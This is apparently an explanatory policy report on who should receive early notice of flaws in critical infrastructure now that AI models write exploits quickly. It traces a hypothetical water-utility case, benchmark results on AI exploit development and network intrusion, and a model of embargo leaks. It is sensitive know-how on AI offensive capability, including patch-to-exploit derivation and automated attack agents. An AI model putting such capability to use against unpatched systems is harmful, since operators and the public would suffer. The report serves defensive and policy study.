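# Who should learn first of flaws in critical infrastructure when AI can write exploits quickly

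## How software flaws are reported and fixed, and what early access means

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a defect in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the owner did not permit, such as reading private files or running commands. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to carry out an attack. A patch changes the software to remove the flaw. A mitigation, such as a firewall rule, lowers the risk but leaves the flaw in place.

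Patches take time to write and more time to reach the machines that need them. If everyone learned of a flaw on the day it was discovered, attackers could use it before any defence existed. People who find serious flaws therefore usually report them privately to those who can fix them and publish at an agreed time, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo, and anyone who learns of the flaw or its patch before publication has advance notice. Advance notice gives recipients time to prepare their defences, but each extra recipient could leak the information.

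AI has put this practice under strain. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity within about a month, and that checking, reporting and patching them became the slow part of the work. AI also shortens the time needed to turn a flaw, or its patch, into a working exploit.

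The parties to a disclosure have fairly standard names. The finder discovers the flaw. The maintainer is responsible for the source code. A distributor, such as a Linux distribution or a cloud company, packages or hosts that software for others. The operator runs the affected systems, and a coordinator passes information among them. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* calls the maintainer the "vendor" and the operator the "deployer", and notes that one organisation often fills several roles. A cloud company, for instance, both supplies software and runs it.

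### One flaw, from discovery to a water utility

A library is ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. In a hypothetical example, a water utility uses a library that unpacks compressed files, though its staff have never heard of it. The library runs in the web server for the utility's billing site and in a remote-access appliance, a box that lets engineers log in from home to the network that controls the pumps. On day 0, a researcher working with an AI model finds that a malformed file makes the library write to memory it should not touch, which could let an attacker take over the machine.

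She writes a proof of concept, an exploit that shows the flaw is real, and sends it to the library's maintainers with a description and the date she plans to publish. If nobody answers, or if more suppliers use the library than she can contact, she can go to a coordinator. CERT/CC also sees a case for involving a coordinator when a flaw could have a major effect on infrastructure.

The maintainers, here two volunteers, have to check the report before they can act on it. Reproducing a clear report may take an afternoon, but they have to get through the reports ahead of it first. The security team for PHP, the programming language behind a large part of the web, published 15 confirmed flaws between July and mid-October 2026. Over the same months, the team also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's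 PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

Once the volunteers accept the report, they or another authorised body reserve a CVE identifier, the public reference number for a flaw. Organisations that can assign these numbers include software companies, open-source projects and national response teams. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisation whose remit best fits the product gets the first chance to assign one. Until publication, the record has the status "RESERVED", which means that the number is in use but the details are not yet public, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's guide *Vulnerability Status*. The CNA rules also require a single identifier for all products that share the flawed code. The utility's web server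 and its appliance will therefore appear under one number, which later helps its staff see that notices from two suppliers concern the same defect.

A tested patch from the volunteers on day 33 would be unremarkable. *Reporting Transparency* (2026), a running list from Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, shows how long fixes take. In its 2026 entries, the font library FreeType fixed its flaws in zero to four days and the Linux kernel took 7 to 31 days, while one flaw in graphics technology from the chip designer Imagination took 101 days. Anthropic says the serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to fix on average. When it published that figure, though, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported to them, so the average presumably reflects the quick cases. PHP took 71 days to fix a flaw deep in its memory management, from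 a report on 11 August 2026 to a release on 21 October.

Most operators get a library from a distributor rather than straight from its maintainers. The distributor has to build and test its own package, so distributors commonly receive advance notice of flaws. The main channel for Linux is a private mailing list with 20 member distributions, including Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu. Openwall, the security project that runs the list, caps the embargo at 14 days and prefers fewer than seven, according to its policy, *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. It also encourages reporters to go to the maintainers first, so that a fix is ready when the distributors hear. In the example, the volunteers write to the list on day 33 and propose publication on day 40. Members may use the information only to prepare their own fix, except in rare emergencies, when they may also protect their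 own most essential systems. They may not warn customers, so a distributor whose users include the water utility cannot tell it about the flaw during that week.

The maker of the remote-access appliance gets no early notice either, because the list admits only operating-system distributions. It learns of the flaw on day 40, when the volunteers release the patch, the distributors release their packages and the researcher posts her description. The CVE record should follow within 24 hours and must follow within 72. The appliance maker then has to build the patched library into its product, test it and ship it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for this interval, when a fix exists but products that contain the code don't yet have it. He argues that the gap considerably lengthens the life of a flaw, and that a flaw is fixed for users only once they have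 installed the update.

Attackers can also start on day 40, by comparing the old code with the new to work out what the patch repairs. Google Project Zero (2019) treats a public source-code patch as roughly equal to publishing the flaw, even when nobody has labelled the change as a security fix. Openwall's list has much the same rule.

The utility then has to install the fixes. Its billing server needs one package from the distributor, which a prepared team can install the same day, but many teams are less prepared. On the day of the PHP release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators had to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the package and how to confirm that it had arrived. The appliance is harder to patch. Suppose its maker ships an update on day 75 and the utility installs it on day 100, the first day it can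 cut the engineers' remote link. Operational technology, meaning the computers that control pumps, valves and circuit breakers, can take far longer. Some machines never get a patch. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that roughly half of the systems vulnerable to the PHP flaws might stay unpatched.

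So the utility is exposed for 60 days after publication, and nobody in the chain has broken a rule or worked unusually slowly.

### Between secrecy and immediate publication

A finder also has two simpler options. She can tell the maintainer and let the maintainer decide everything else, including when to publish, or she can publish at once.

Project Zero's researchers say that for more than a decade they let software companies set the date for disclosing flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A company that alone controls the timing has little reason to hurry, and its users cannot protect themselves against a flaw they do not know about. Keeping the flaw secret does not reliably protect them either, because attackers regularly find or buy the same flaws.

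Immediate publication removes the delay, but CERT/CC objects that a warning without a remedy can give attackers an advantage until one is available. The utility in the example could do very little with a warning on day 0, because it could not repair the library and might not even know that its systems contained it.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that keeps a flaw secret long enough to prepare a fix, then makes it public. CERT/CC has organised disclosures since its founding in 1988, and its *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the work as gathering information from finders, arranging who shares it with whom, and telling the public about both the flaw and the remedy. Two international standards, ISO/IEC 29147 on disclosure and ISO/IEC 30111 on the handling of reports, set out the basic procedure for a supplier. Cases with many suppliers need further guidance, which FIRST, the Forum of Incident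 Response and Security Teams, provided in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). The advice includes limiting the exposure of everyone with a stake in the outcome and responding quickly if a flaw becomes public early. The guidelines are voluntary, and HackerOne's catalogue of disclosure rules classes them as recommended.

The guidance doesn't say how long the secrecy should last. By convention, the maintainer usually gets 90 days to produce a patch, and people then get more time to install it before the technical details are published. Anthropic puts that extra time at about 45 days. Google Project Zero allows 30, an addition that Willis (2021) announced. Its *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch that arrives on day 47, with the details published on day 77. If no patch arrives by day 90, the details are normally published anyway.

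Project Zero uses "coordinated disclosure" only for the older arrangement in which the software company picks the disclosure date, and contrasts its own deadlines with that arrangement. Most others, including Anthropic, also use the term for private reports with a deadline, and it has that wider sense below.

Project Zero has had to defend publishing unpatched flaws on day 90. It says this seldom happens. Of 2,131 flaws that the team had reported under a 90-day deadline and counted as new or fixed by July 2025, 95 became public without a patch. The team also credits the deadline with faster work, including at one company whose response time improved by 40 percent over seven years. Finally, it argues that a typical report covers only one link in a chain of flaws, that turning it into a practical attack takes substantial further work, and that anyone able to do that work could find a comparable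 flaw unaided. That argument was reasonable when skilled labour was scarce, but it gets weaker as AI makes that labour cheap. AI also weakens the case for the 30 or 45 days after the patch, which are useful only if a good share of operators can install it before attackers have worked out the flaw. In the example, the details would come out on day 70, five days before the appliance maker ships its update.

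### What critical infrastructure runs on

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water, hospitals, banks and communications, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. Much of the software in them is general-purpose code. A hospital runs the same operating systems, web servers and encryption libraries as a shop. It didn't write this software and can't repair it, so it has to wait for a supplier to provide a fix, and that supplier may be waiting for another.

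This dependence is hard to measure, and the available figures are indirect. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that it says support much of the internet. One of them, the encryption library wolfSSL, is in billions of devices, and Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Greig cites estimates that more than 70 percent of websites use PHP. Shared components also turn up in products that few buyers would connect with them. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat among the companies that issued advisories about the PHP flaws while suppliers checked which of their products were affected. The first three make the kind of network and security equipment that utilities and hospitals put between their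 own systems and the internet.

None of these figures is broken down by sector, so they cannot show what share of a power grid or a water system depends on such code. They do indicate that a serious flaw in a popular library would very likely reach every sector at once, through suppliers that operators chose without considering that library.

### Two things that "early access" can mean

"Early access" refers to two advantages. One is advance notice of a particular flaw or its patch. The other is model access, which is permission to use an AI system whose ability to find or exploit flaws is withheld from the public.

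Openwall's list gives advance notice of flaws without involving an AI model. The security contact of a small distribution such as Slackware can hear of a serious flaw up to 14 days before the public. To qualify, a distribution must meet nine conditions, including a public record of releasing fixes within ten days, the ability to handle encrypted mail, and an endorsement from someone already trusted.

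A company can have early access to a model without early notice of the flaws it finds. Mythos Preview helped one bank in Anthropic's partner programme stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Meanwhile, Anthropic was using the same model to find flaws in open-source projects and reporting them to each project's maintainers. Its account of the programme mentions no right for partners to see those reports, so maintainers could have known for weeks about a flaw in a library the bank relied on without the bank knowing.

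Advance notice covers one flaw, usually one that somebody has already confirmed, and it loses its value on the day of publication. Early access to a model lets the user search any code they can obtain, for as long as the permission lasts, but the results need checking. Security firms and Anthropic examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and about one in ten was not a real flaw. Finding a flaw also doesn't give the user the power to fix it. If the water utility had used the model to find the defect in its appliance, it would still have had to report the defect to the supplier and wait for a fix, like the researcher on day 0.

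Someone with a capable model may find a flaw that is already under embargo, and so learn the secret without anyone sharing it. In August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported the PHP memory flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Limiting a report to approved recipients doesn't prevent other people from finding the flaw themselves.

In the example, the water utility learned of the flaw on day 40, at the same time as any attacker who was paying attention. This resulted from choices made by the researcher, two volunteers and the keepers of a mailing list, none of whom knew that a water supply was involved. They gave early notice to 20 distributions, but not to the appliance maker or the utility. They could have sent only a warning to have staff ready on day 40. They could also have given two or thirty days' notice instead of seven, and made the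 duty not to warn customers looser or stricter. An AI company whose model found the flaw might want a say in these choices, and so might a government accountable for the water supply.

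## How fast AI turns a flaw or a patch into an attack

The water utility in the example ran vulnerable systems for up to 60 days after the patch came out. The danger depends on how soon an attacker can have a working exploit and how much they can do with it.

Claims that AI has made attacks fast often fail to distinguish four abilities. A model might find an unknown flaw, write an exploit for a flaw described to it, derive an exploit from a patch by comparing the old code with the new, or carry out a whole intrusion, from first access to the attacker's goal. Finding unknown flaws threatens the disclosure embargo, while exploiting described or patched flaws shortens the time operators have to respond after publication. Skill at intrusion determines how much harm follows from one unpatched machine.

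### Finding unknown flaws

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran Mythos Preview on the unreleased source code of Firefox 150 and identified 271 security flaws, according to *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150*. A month earlier, Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, had found 22 in Firefox 148. The two counts are a rough comparison of the models' abilities, because they also depend on how long and how carefully each search ran, and Mozilla did not discuss the severity of the 271. Still, Mythos Preview found hundreds of flaws that earlier reviews had missed in one of the most heavily examined programs in the world.

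Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tried two OpenAI models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had success rates of 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Some challenges allow the model to use a known flaw, so these rates don't measure discovery alone. SecurityWeek describes a clearer example of discovery from OpenAI's own testing, in which GPT-6 Astra found two previously unreported flaws during an evaluation on recently disclosed ones.

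Criminals have begun to do the same. In May 2026, Google announced that it had identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maintainer knows about it. This exploit got past two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the group planned a wide-scale attack, which Google may have prevented by discovering the exploit first. Google was highly confident that a model had found and weaponised the flaw, and The Next Web lists signs of this in the code, including textbook-style formatting and an invented severity score. AI use would be much harder to detect from such signs if the attacker tidied up the code.

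### From a description or a patch to an exploit

In March 2026, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, it reported that this did not hold for Mythos Preview, based on a comparison of the two models on Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made the task into a benchmark of 50 groups of crashes, with five attempts at each. In those 250 attempts, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in another 29, gaining control of some of the processor's working memory.

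The set-up alone can't explain so large a gap, but it limits what can be concluded from the result. Anthropic had run the earlier attempts less systematically than the later ones. The engine ran without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines an attacker who has taken over the engine. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, many of which may have relied on the same few flaws. Firefox 148 had already fixed all of the flaws.

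In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report results on a much wider sample. They ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, a benchmark developed by researchers at Berkeley and three other institutions. It contains 898 patched flaws in the Linux kernel, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and many open-source projects. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to get its own code running on the target. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, or 17 percent, and Opus 4.6 on 15 flaws. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview got its code running through a different flaw from the one it was given. These runs had some standard defences switched off, which made the task easier, but the two-hour limit made it harder than it would be for an attacker who can wait a day.

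Attackers who have only a patch start with less information, because nobody has told them what the flaw is. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, comes closest to their situation. For each of 41 flaws in V8, which runs inside Chrome, Edge and much server software, the model receives a vulnerable build and the patch, and must write an exploit. Automatic checks score each attempt on 16 steps towards full control of the V8 process, which in a browser is roughly control of one tab. Over two versions of the test with three attempts each, Mythos Preview gained full control for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so for any flaw with the same tools, though one did for two flaws with its own private tools. OpenAI has since reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra.

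Exploits for one flaw, from 2023, were already public, so a model could in principle have remembered them. But the public exploits were unreliable, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It used a route that one of ExploitBench's designers had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex, so it evidently did more than recall an old answer. An attacker looking at a new release also has to work out which of its changes fixes a security flaw. ExploitBench doesn't test this step, because it gives the model that change.

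### Carrying out a whole intrusion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, where AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

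AI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. The models started with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and AISI told them only the goal, which was administrator control of the research department's Windows systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported figure of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 was for the single best run.

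AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer can do with them. Other conditions of the test also limit what the result means:

- A configuration error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to starting with an existing foothold.
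- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off, because it did not work well inside the simulation.
- The machines had patches only from before September, while the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place on 10 to 13 November, a date that Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives.

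The range's network was more than two months behind on patches. That would be a serious weakness in a test of defence at its best, but here it is almost an advantage because it makes the network resemble the water utility's. The range was also small and had no cloud services or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to navigate. AISI thinks better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide would improve the results further. The models have shown that they can go from a foothold to control of a carefully configured network for less than the price of a day's consultancy, if nobody stops them. The test provides little evidence about whether they can get in from outside or avoid notice.

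How much the missing defenders matter depends on the victim. In a 2026 exercise, testers from the US cyber defence agency CISA got into both a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly detected and contained them, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts, Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*.

Automated attacks on real targets seem to be fast and conspicuous. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' growing use of AI agents, including a case in which Russian-speaking hackers used a system called exploit_agent to run what Google considers the first fully automated cyberattack. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes frameworks in which several AI agents work together to speed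 up multi-stage intrusions. The tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left noisy traces, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), yet they succeeded on their own. This shows that the ability exists outside the laboratory, but we can't tell from one case how often such attacks fail.

The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September 2026. It attributes this largely to freely available hacking frameworks that run on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get. For now, most of the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC sees exploit old flaws that were left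 unfixed, rather than flaws revealed by recent patches.

### What time to exploit measures

Time to exploit is the date of a flaw's first known use in an attack minus the date of its publication. If the library flaw in the water utility's appliance became public on day 40 and the first known attack came on day 44, the time to exploit is four days. If investigators later discover an attack from day 30, it becomes minus ten. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as publication. A fix may appear in public source code days before the security notice or the CVE record, and counting from the notice then makes the attacker look faster.

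In a real case from February 2026, similar to the example, an AI research agent made by the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an attacker run commands without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers use the flaw within four days of its publication and five more groups within seven. There is no sign that the attackers needed AI to exploit it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosures with known exploitation from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Markovic (2026) notes in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that this is about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

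Any average time to exploit covers only that small fraction of flaws. The other 430 have no first use to measure, so an average of "four days" does not mean that attackers exploit a typical flaw within four days. Leaving out unexploited flaws also makes recent flaws look faster to exploit than old ones. If the data end in August 2026, a flaw published that month is counted only if attackers exploited it within weeks, while they had twenty months to exploit one published in January 2025.

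Late detection, by contrast, can make the recorded interval too long, because the first attack detected is often not the first that happened. The true interval may even be negative. Better monitoring would also shorten the recorded interval, even if attackers got no faster.

Zero-days cause a less obvious problem, because their time to exploit is negative by definition. Google counted 90 of them in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026), and about 11 a month in 2026. If these are included in the totals of 127 and 141, they make up about 70 percent of the exploited flaws in 2025 and about 60 percent in 2026. The median time to exploit is then below zero in both years, however quickly attackers exploit patched flaws. An average could even rise while things got worse for operators, if attackers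 began to exploit many more flaws just after publication. It would be more useful to measure what share of all the flaws published in a given month had been attacked within one day, seven days and thirty days.

Subtracting the zero-days leaves the flaws that were first used after publication, when a patch could have helped the attackers. By this rough estimate, such flaws rose from about three a month in 2025 to nearly seven a month in 2026. This fits Google's conclusion that the rise came from fast, targeted use of serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). However, zero-days also rose.

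It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. Google's researchers write only that "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI analyse patches and announcements than to look for new flaws. Their data show that someone used a flaw, but an exploit usually doesn't show how it was written. Part of the rise may be due to more flaws being disclosed. Exploited flaws per month went up by about two thirds between 2025 and 2026, while disclosures in 2026 averaged around 7,600 a month, 50% more than in January. However, the increase in disclosures is a poor explanation for the rise in exploitation of the most dangerous flaws. In 2025, attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rates as high risk. In the first eight months of 2026, they exploited 75, which is four times as many per month.

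AI may have given attackers better material by finding more serious flaws, but the evidence is shaky. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, against 26 percent of the rest. But Google rates about 97 percent of the flaws in each group as low or medium risk, and the groups differ almost entirely in the split between those two ratings. CVE records also have no standard label for AI discoveries, and the research programmes that use AI tend to point it at sensitive software, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

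Attacks were also getting faster before Mythos Preview was available to anyone outside Anthropic. *Google Cloud Report: AI Accelerates Attacks on Third-Party Software* summarises a March 2026 study of the second half of 2025, in which Google's cloud security team found that the window between disclosure and mass exploitation had shrunk from weeks to days. Mass exploitation comes later than first use, so this is a different measure from time to exploit.

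### Does publishing a patch publish the exploit?

Releasing a patch amounts to releasing an exploit only if attackers can see the patch, the change reveals the flaw, a model can then produce an exploit with little effort, and enough targets remain unpatched when the exploit is ready.

Anyone can see a patch to open-source code, often before users can install it. When a program comes without source code, attackers can compare the versions before and after a patch to find what changed. They cannot do this with a cloud service, because the provider changes the software on its own machines and customers never receive a copy. Cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws this way without requesting a CVE identifier. Updates that go only to paying customers are harder to get than public ones, but an attacker may be able to buy or steal one.

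A patch reveals more about a flaw when little else changed with it. Attackers can learn nearly everything from a two-line correction in a release labelled as a security fix. They learn much less if the maintainer rewrites the whole component or removes the feature that contained the flaw. A fix can also be hard to find among hundreds of ordinary edits, but AI probably weakens that protection, because a model can examine every edit where a person would have to choose. None of the benchmarks above measures how well models find fixes this way.

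GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so it now seems safe to assume that exploits for browser-engine flaws are cheap to produce. The assumption is weaker for flaws that only crash a program, flaws that need a second flaw to be useful, and flaws in equipment that attackers can't obtain for testing, such as some industrial controllers. The cost also depends on which models an attacker can use. OpenAI gives only approved security users access to the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests. Such restrictions delay wider access to similar capabilities by only months, since The Decoder reports that openly available models match the cyber performance of the best closed models from four months earlier, at a fraction of the cost. The best models are also improving quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80 percent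 reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

There are few unpatched targets where software updates itself, as browsers usually do, or where a cloud provider updates everyone at once, but many among appliances, embedded devices and anything an operator has to patch by hand. About 14 percent of the flaws exploited in the first eight months of 2026 were in security appliances and other equipment at the edge of a network. An attacker also has to be able to reach the unpatched machine, so a vulnerable library on a computer that never opens a file from outside is a poor target, however long it stays unpatched.

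The argument is therefore strongest for a small, public fix to a remotely reachable flaw in software that people update by hand. The library in the water utility's appliance fits that description. An attacker could plausibly have an exploit within hours or days of the patch, while the appliance maker needs 35 days just to ship its update. Gaining time before the patch becomes public helps more than withholding the technical details afterward, which does little because the patch already contains most of them.

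A patch gives attackers the ability to exploit a flaw, but not a reason to do so. As far as anyone can see, they have exploited only one of the 431 flaws so far. It would be unwise to count on that restraint once exploits become easy to write.

### Defenders gain speed too

Defenders can use the same tools. Mozilla fixed flaws that attackers might otherwise have found, and Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". A maintainer can use a model to check a report, write a patch and test it. Defenders may also get the strongest models first, and AISI regards the months before open models catch up as time to prepare. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a UK government partnership that is exploring how to use frontier models in public-sector cyber defence.

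This may well be right in the long run. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI to become part of writing software and to make code harder to exploit than ever. He also warns of a critical period of risk before then, while people are still hardening existing software. Events so far fit both parts of his forecast. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The increase that the NCSC reported in November had only just begun.

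David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers will keep the advantage for now because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. An attacker whose automated tool breaks something can try another target, but a water utility that makes the same mistake may stop its own pumps. AI has sped up finding flaws and writing fixes, but the appliance maker still has to test its update on real hardware, and the utility still has to wait for a day when it can cut its engineers' remote link. Faster discovery also gives the utility more patches to install, and attackers can study each one that becomes public.

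## How long a flaw can be kept secret, and how many can be told

If attackers can turn a public patch into an exploit within days, much of the preparation has to happen while the flaw is still secret. Even when the finder does everything right, someone else may find the same flaw (independent rediscovery) or a recipient may leak it. A longer embargo leaves more time for both.

### Rediscovery before AI

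Two estimates from 2017 still frame the discussion. Both belong to an argument about whether governments should keep flaws for spying or report them.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a private collection of zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. It found that after a year, other people had discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile. The figure was below 1 percent for the first 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, and only 40 percent after 14 years, according to the news site CyberScoop. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), used records of flaws in widely used products and found a higher rate than RAND's one-year figure. It was 12.7 percent overall, ranging from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android.

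The two teams counted different things. RAND's flaws came from a group that wanted its exploits to last and so presumably preferred flaws that others would struggle to find. Chrome and Android attract many researchers, who tend to look in the same places. Lawfare also points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, so its figure excludes anyone who found one and kept quiet.

In their joint Black Hat talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, the two teams stressed that the time span also matters. RAND's 5.7 percent is a yearly rate, while the 12.7 percent is a share of a whole dataset. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. If that month starts with the first report, at least 6 percent of Chrome flaws and 13 percent of Android flaws had a second finder within 30 days. RAND's figure for 90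 days is less than 1 percent.

### What AI-assisted finders run into

In spring 2026, maintainers began describing frequent cases of separate groups finding the same flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), an email thread among people who handle security for open-source projects, Greg KH wrote that the Linux kernel was getting duplicate reports from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Clemens Lang of Red Hat had just described several groups using language models to find the same flaw while it was under embargo. Bagnall (2026), a developer at Samba, which lets Linux and Windows machines share files, wrote that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once.

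After this experience, the Linux kernel's security team made it a rule that anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance must treat it as public, though they should keep the input that triggers it private. The reason, according to the team's guide *Security bugs* in the kernel documentation, is that several researchers keep finding such bugs at once, "often on the same day".

Controlled tests suggest less overlap. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the exact file containing each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The sample is tiny, and much stronger models have come out since May. PentesterLab (2026) summarises another experiment, in which Anthropic had 45 AI agents look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that could coordinate found many flaws that independently assigned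 agents missed, and the two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

These results are compatible if a large program contains many flaws, some much easier to find than others. Searchers with similar tools would find the same easy flaws at about the same time, then go on to find different ones. Rediscovery would then be common for easily found flaws in popular code and rare for hard-to-find flaws in code that few people examine. The kernel may be close to the worst case for rediscovery.

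More people are also finding flaws. *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), reports that 2.6 times as many distinct finders were credited in CVE records from January to October 2026 as a year earlier. People with no earlier credit received 70 percent of the credits.

The collision rate is hard to measure precisely because most collisions happen in private. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mobile apps, does not claim to be the first to find the flaws it reports, since maintainers also receive reports that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic could probably supply better data. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) counts a real flaw as a valid finding even if someone else had already reported it, so the 94.2 percent of reviewed findings that proved valid includes an unknown number of duplicates.

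Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who report what they find, but an embargo fails when an attacker finds the flaw, and attackers may search less or search elsewhere. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large technology firms in Anthropic's partner programme with Chinese firms that could not join. The partners more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, yet the number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 percent. Attackers apparently knew few of the additional flaws. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese firms publish flaws under different rules and unnoticed attacks go unrecorded. There are also counterexamples, such as the PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks and attackers were trying to exploit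 before the embargo ended.

### A simple model of an embargo

A short calculation shows how rediscovery and leaks combine. Every number in it is illustrative. Suppose attackers find the flaw at a daily rate r and each of n recipients leaks it at a daily rate e. If the rates are constant and the events independent, the probability that the secret survives T days is:

exp(−(r + ne)T)

If r is 0.005 (a one in 200 chance each day) and e is 0.0002 (one in 5,000 per recipient each day), a flaw has about an 81 percent chance of staying secret for 30 days when 10 recipients know of it, and about a 47 percent chance when 100 do.

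An r of 0.005 means that attackers find a third of flaws within 81 days. That would roughly match Samba's experience if its duplicates arrived within an ordinary 90-day embargo and attackers searched as effectively as honest reporters do. The assumption about attackers is pessimistic. RAND's figure of 5.7 percent a year is about 0.00016 a day, roughly a thirtieth of the first rate. The table shows survival at both rates, with e unchanged.

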